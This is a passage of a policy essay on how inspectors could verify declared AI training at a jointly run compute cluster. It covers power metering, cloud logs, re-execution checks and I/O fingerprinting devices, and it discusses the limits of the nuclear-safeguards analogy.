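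*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether a sensor clamped to a chip's power supply could reveal forbidden training, using one H200 chip. Kimpson recorded the permitted work (answering requests and standing idle) and fitted software to flag anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. Two earlier studies instead used software that learned to recognise training from examples. Both reached 97 to 98% accuracy, but one detected only 43% of training under a disguise it had not been prepared for.

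The method raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to look for alarms on many chips at once. The rate is uncertain because it comes from a single alarm. Kimpson used a small model and did not test an operator who adapted the disguise to evade the detector.

Someone planning to hide training could tamper with the recording of permitted work that sets the software's alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the threshold, the software missed every window of one kind of hidden training, with no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would need to control the chips while making the recording, much as they verify the piping of a new enrichment plant before it starts operating.

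A single meter for the whole site would be easier to install. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated one that takes two or more readings a second. The simulated meter detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The best disguise they found, varying the amount of work in each round, escaped detection over a full day in 13% of runs. In small training experiments, this disguise also required 93 to 267% more computing to get an equally good model. No one has yet repeated these results at a real data centre, and other loads with a similar rhythm could set off the alarm.

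Power readings would help most at a cluster whose operators say it does no training. The cluster in the 51/49 example is rented out for training, so its readings would show the rhythm of training even if every run were declared. Neither study tested whether inspectors could use a meter to distinguish a declared run from an extra one.

Inspectors need the cluster's logs to check how much computing each customer used. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers add up each customer's operations, compare the total with the hours billed, and report twice a year. In July 2026, American export rules did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud. Like Euratom's monthly lists, these reports would arrive too late for a 30-day run. Bills are still useful evidence because the provider gains from overstating the hours and the customer gains from understating them. They lose that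 value if the two collude, or if the provider trains its own model and bills nobody.

Finally, inspectors could pick a few declared jobs at random and run them again. Chips round their results differently depending on the order in which they add numbers, so an honest repeat can differ slightly from the original, and a cheat can hide changes small enough to look like rounding differences. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that most of these differences have fixed causes. Repeats matched the originals bit for bit when he used the same chip type, software and number of requests processed together, except with some software for compressed models. He also reproduced the results of four types of Nvidia chip on ordinary processors, so inspectors might not need identical hardware.

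*DiFR* (2025) describes a method that tolerates the remaining noise. It compares a provider's output with that of a trusted copy of the model, and it detected a heavily compressed substitute within 300 tokens (word fragments). Both results apply to the use of finished models. For training, Baker and colleagues say it is still an open problem to catch code and data designed to fool a check that repeats only part of the training.

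In the 51/49 example, where the foreign cloud firm runs the cluster, these parties would hold the evidence.

| Check | Who holds the evidence | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and serial numbers | the cloud firm | the exporter's shipping records, a physical sample |
| Location | the chip maker, if it runs the servers | a visit to the site |
| Power use | the cloud firm and the host's power company | a meter that inspectors own |
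| Logs of large jobs | the cloud firm | the developer's bills, power readings |
| Repeated calculations | the developer for the model and data, the cloud firm for the software settings | a second run on computers that both sides trust |

The host state's best independent source is the power supply, which it can meter without the cloud firm's help.

### What the partners would want to hide

The compromise on the centrifuge halls let inspectors visit at two hours' notice, with the machines out of sight. A walk through a server hall would cause less trouble, because an inspector couldn't see the secrets, which are the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the finished model), the customers' data and the developer's code. It would also be less useful, because the racks look similar whatever runs on them.

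Two hours' notice would also be too long, because an operator can stop a job and delete its files in minutes. Computing leaves no particles that inspectors could collect afterward by swiping surfaces, as they can at an enrichment plant. The evidence therefore has to be recorded while the job runs, in a form that does not expose the job's content.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a device for this, which would sit on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. It would work in three steps:

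1. The device computes a hash of all data passing through, which is a short code that changes if the data change and from which nobody can reconstruct them.
2. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data. An optical splitter lets the owner see everything that goes to the inspectors, so the device cannot secretly send them more.
3. Later, inspectors pick hashes at random. The owner must send the matching data to a separate secure facility, which repeats the work and checks it without showing the data to the inspectors.

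If the owner had falsified one in every thousand records, inspectors making 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic the cluster handled. The arrangement resembles the joint seals on centrifuge documents.

The device exists only as a specification, though Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. It would make it hard to get the results of undeclared work out of the cluster unnoticed, but it would not stop the work itself. Someone would also have to monitor the building, since a person could carry a model out on a disk or install a hidden transmitter. The checks also require a secure facility. In the 51/49 example, the host, the cloud firm, its home state and the developer would all have to trust that facility, and the state where it was located could seize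 its contents.

The device could partly fill one gap in the joint-venture patterns, which is that a developer can download its finished model without any account recording it. A model sent out by cable would pass through the device, and inspectors could demand an explanation of that traffic. They would then know that something had left, but not where anyone copied it afterwards.

Security features inside the chips could give inspectors more detail by logging what the chips ran. Baker and colleagues think these features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But inspectors would have to trust the chips' supplier, which at a Saudi cluster with American chips would be a company from one of the two interested states.

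The methods most ready for use need no access to the model. Baker and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and interviews with staff, alongside the work of national intelligence agencies. These methods have precedents, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A joint venture has some advantage here if its engineers come from both partners and can report to someone outside the company. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could evade checks on and around the chips until research advances substantially. For the next few years, then, inspectors with restricted access to a shared cluster would count chips, meter power and interview staff.

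### Does the nuclear comparison fail?

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, recommends standards bodies like those for aviation and telecommunications instead of the nuclear model. Hatz found similar criticism in much of the literature she reviewed. She concluded that the comparison can be useful without being close, because it provides concepts, warnings about what will not work, and precedents that make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a fair defence of the research, but anyone who wants to inspect a cluster needs the practical parts of the comparison to hold.

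**Anyone who has a trained model can copy it, and nothing goes missing.** Some therefore propose controlling the chips. Backovsky and Bryson note in *Going Nuclear?* that computing is physical and takes space and energy. Belfield adds that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas six to 59 manufacturers make each type of sensitive nuclear equipment. AI Frontiers objects that smugglers have taken advanced chips to China despite controls, that other countries will catch up, and that better algorithms reduce the need for chips.

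Controlling chips is a reasonable answer to the objection for large training runs, at least while these need thousands of chips, but not for finished models that have left the cluster. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling computing, acknowledge this limit. The closer nuclear parallel to a model is a centrifuge drawing, and Urenco's secrecy rules failed to keep such drawings from Khan.

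**Customers work from other countries.** A utility has to take delivery of its uranium, but a developer can use a cluster for months without sending anyone there. The defenders answer that the machines stay in one place, so inspectors can work where the chips are and require the operator to identify its customers. Avellar and Grunewald would have exporters, and perhaps cloud firms, compare a customer's declared purpose with its actual business. They rate this check as weak on its own, because a front company can have a plausible business. Remote access is a good objection to relying on the customer's own government, but a much weaker one to a joint venture, whose partners can refuse to rent to any customer whose owners they cannot identify.

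**The same chips serve many purposes.** Backovsky and Bryson reply that the IAEA already deals with many uses of nuclear technology, including medicine, agriculture and power. But uranium has measurable limits that correspond roughly to danger, such as 20% enrichment and the significant quantity. AI Frontiers argues that AI's strategic value grows gradually, whereas even an old and simple nuclear weapon transforms a state's position. If so, inspectors have no computing equivalent of the significant quantity to look for.

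Belfield treats the 10^26 threshold as a proxy for a model's capabilities and risks, and expects it to rise. That is a sensible use of the number, but the decisive check is still testing the model itself. Baker and colleagues also distinguish between whether a declaration is true and whether the model meets the rules. Accounts of computing can help inspectors verify the declaration but cannot establish whether the model complies, so the objection applies to any scheme that relies on those accounts alone.

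No treaty obliges anyone to admit inspectors to an AI cluster, and Hatz's review suggests why that may remain so. Several of the works she covers note that governments do not share a view of AI's dangers comparable to the one they held of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. In one of them, Boudreaux argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of weapons. Backovsky and Bryson are more hopeful. They think the main lesson of the IAEA is the need for a secretariat with technical skill and enough independence to contradict powerful members, as the IAEA did over Iraq in 2003.

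Inspections of a shared cluster could begin before such a body exists. The IAEA inspected particular plants under separate agreements before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, and the partners in a cluster could write inspections into their contract, the export licence or an agreement between their two governments. Such an agreement would cover only the site it named, so inspectors would have no right to search for a second one. The host could also stop admitting inspectors if the partners fell out.
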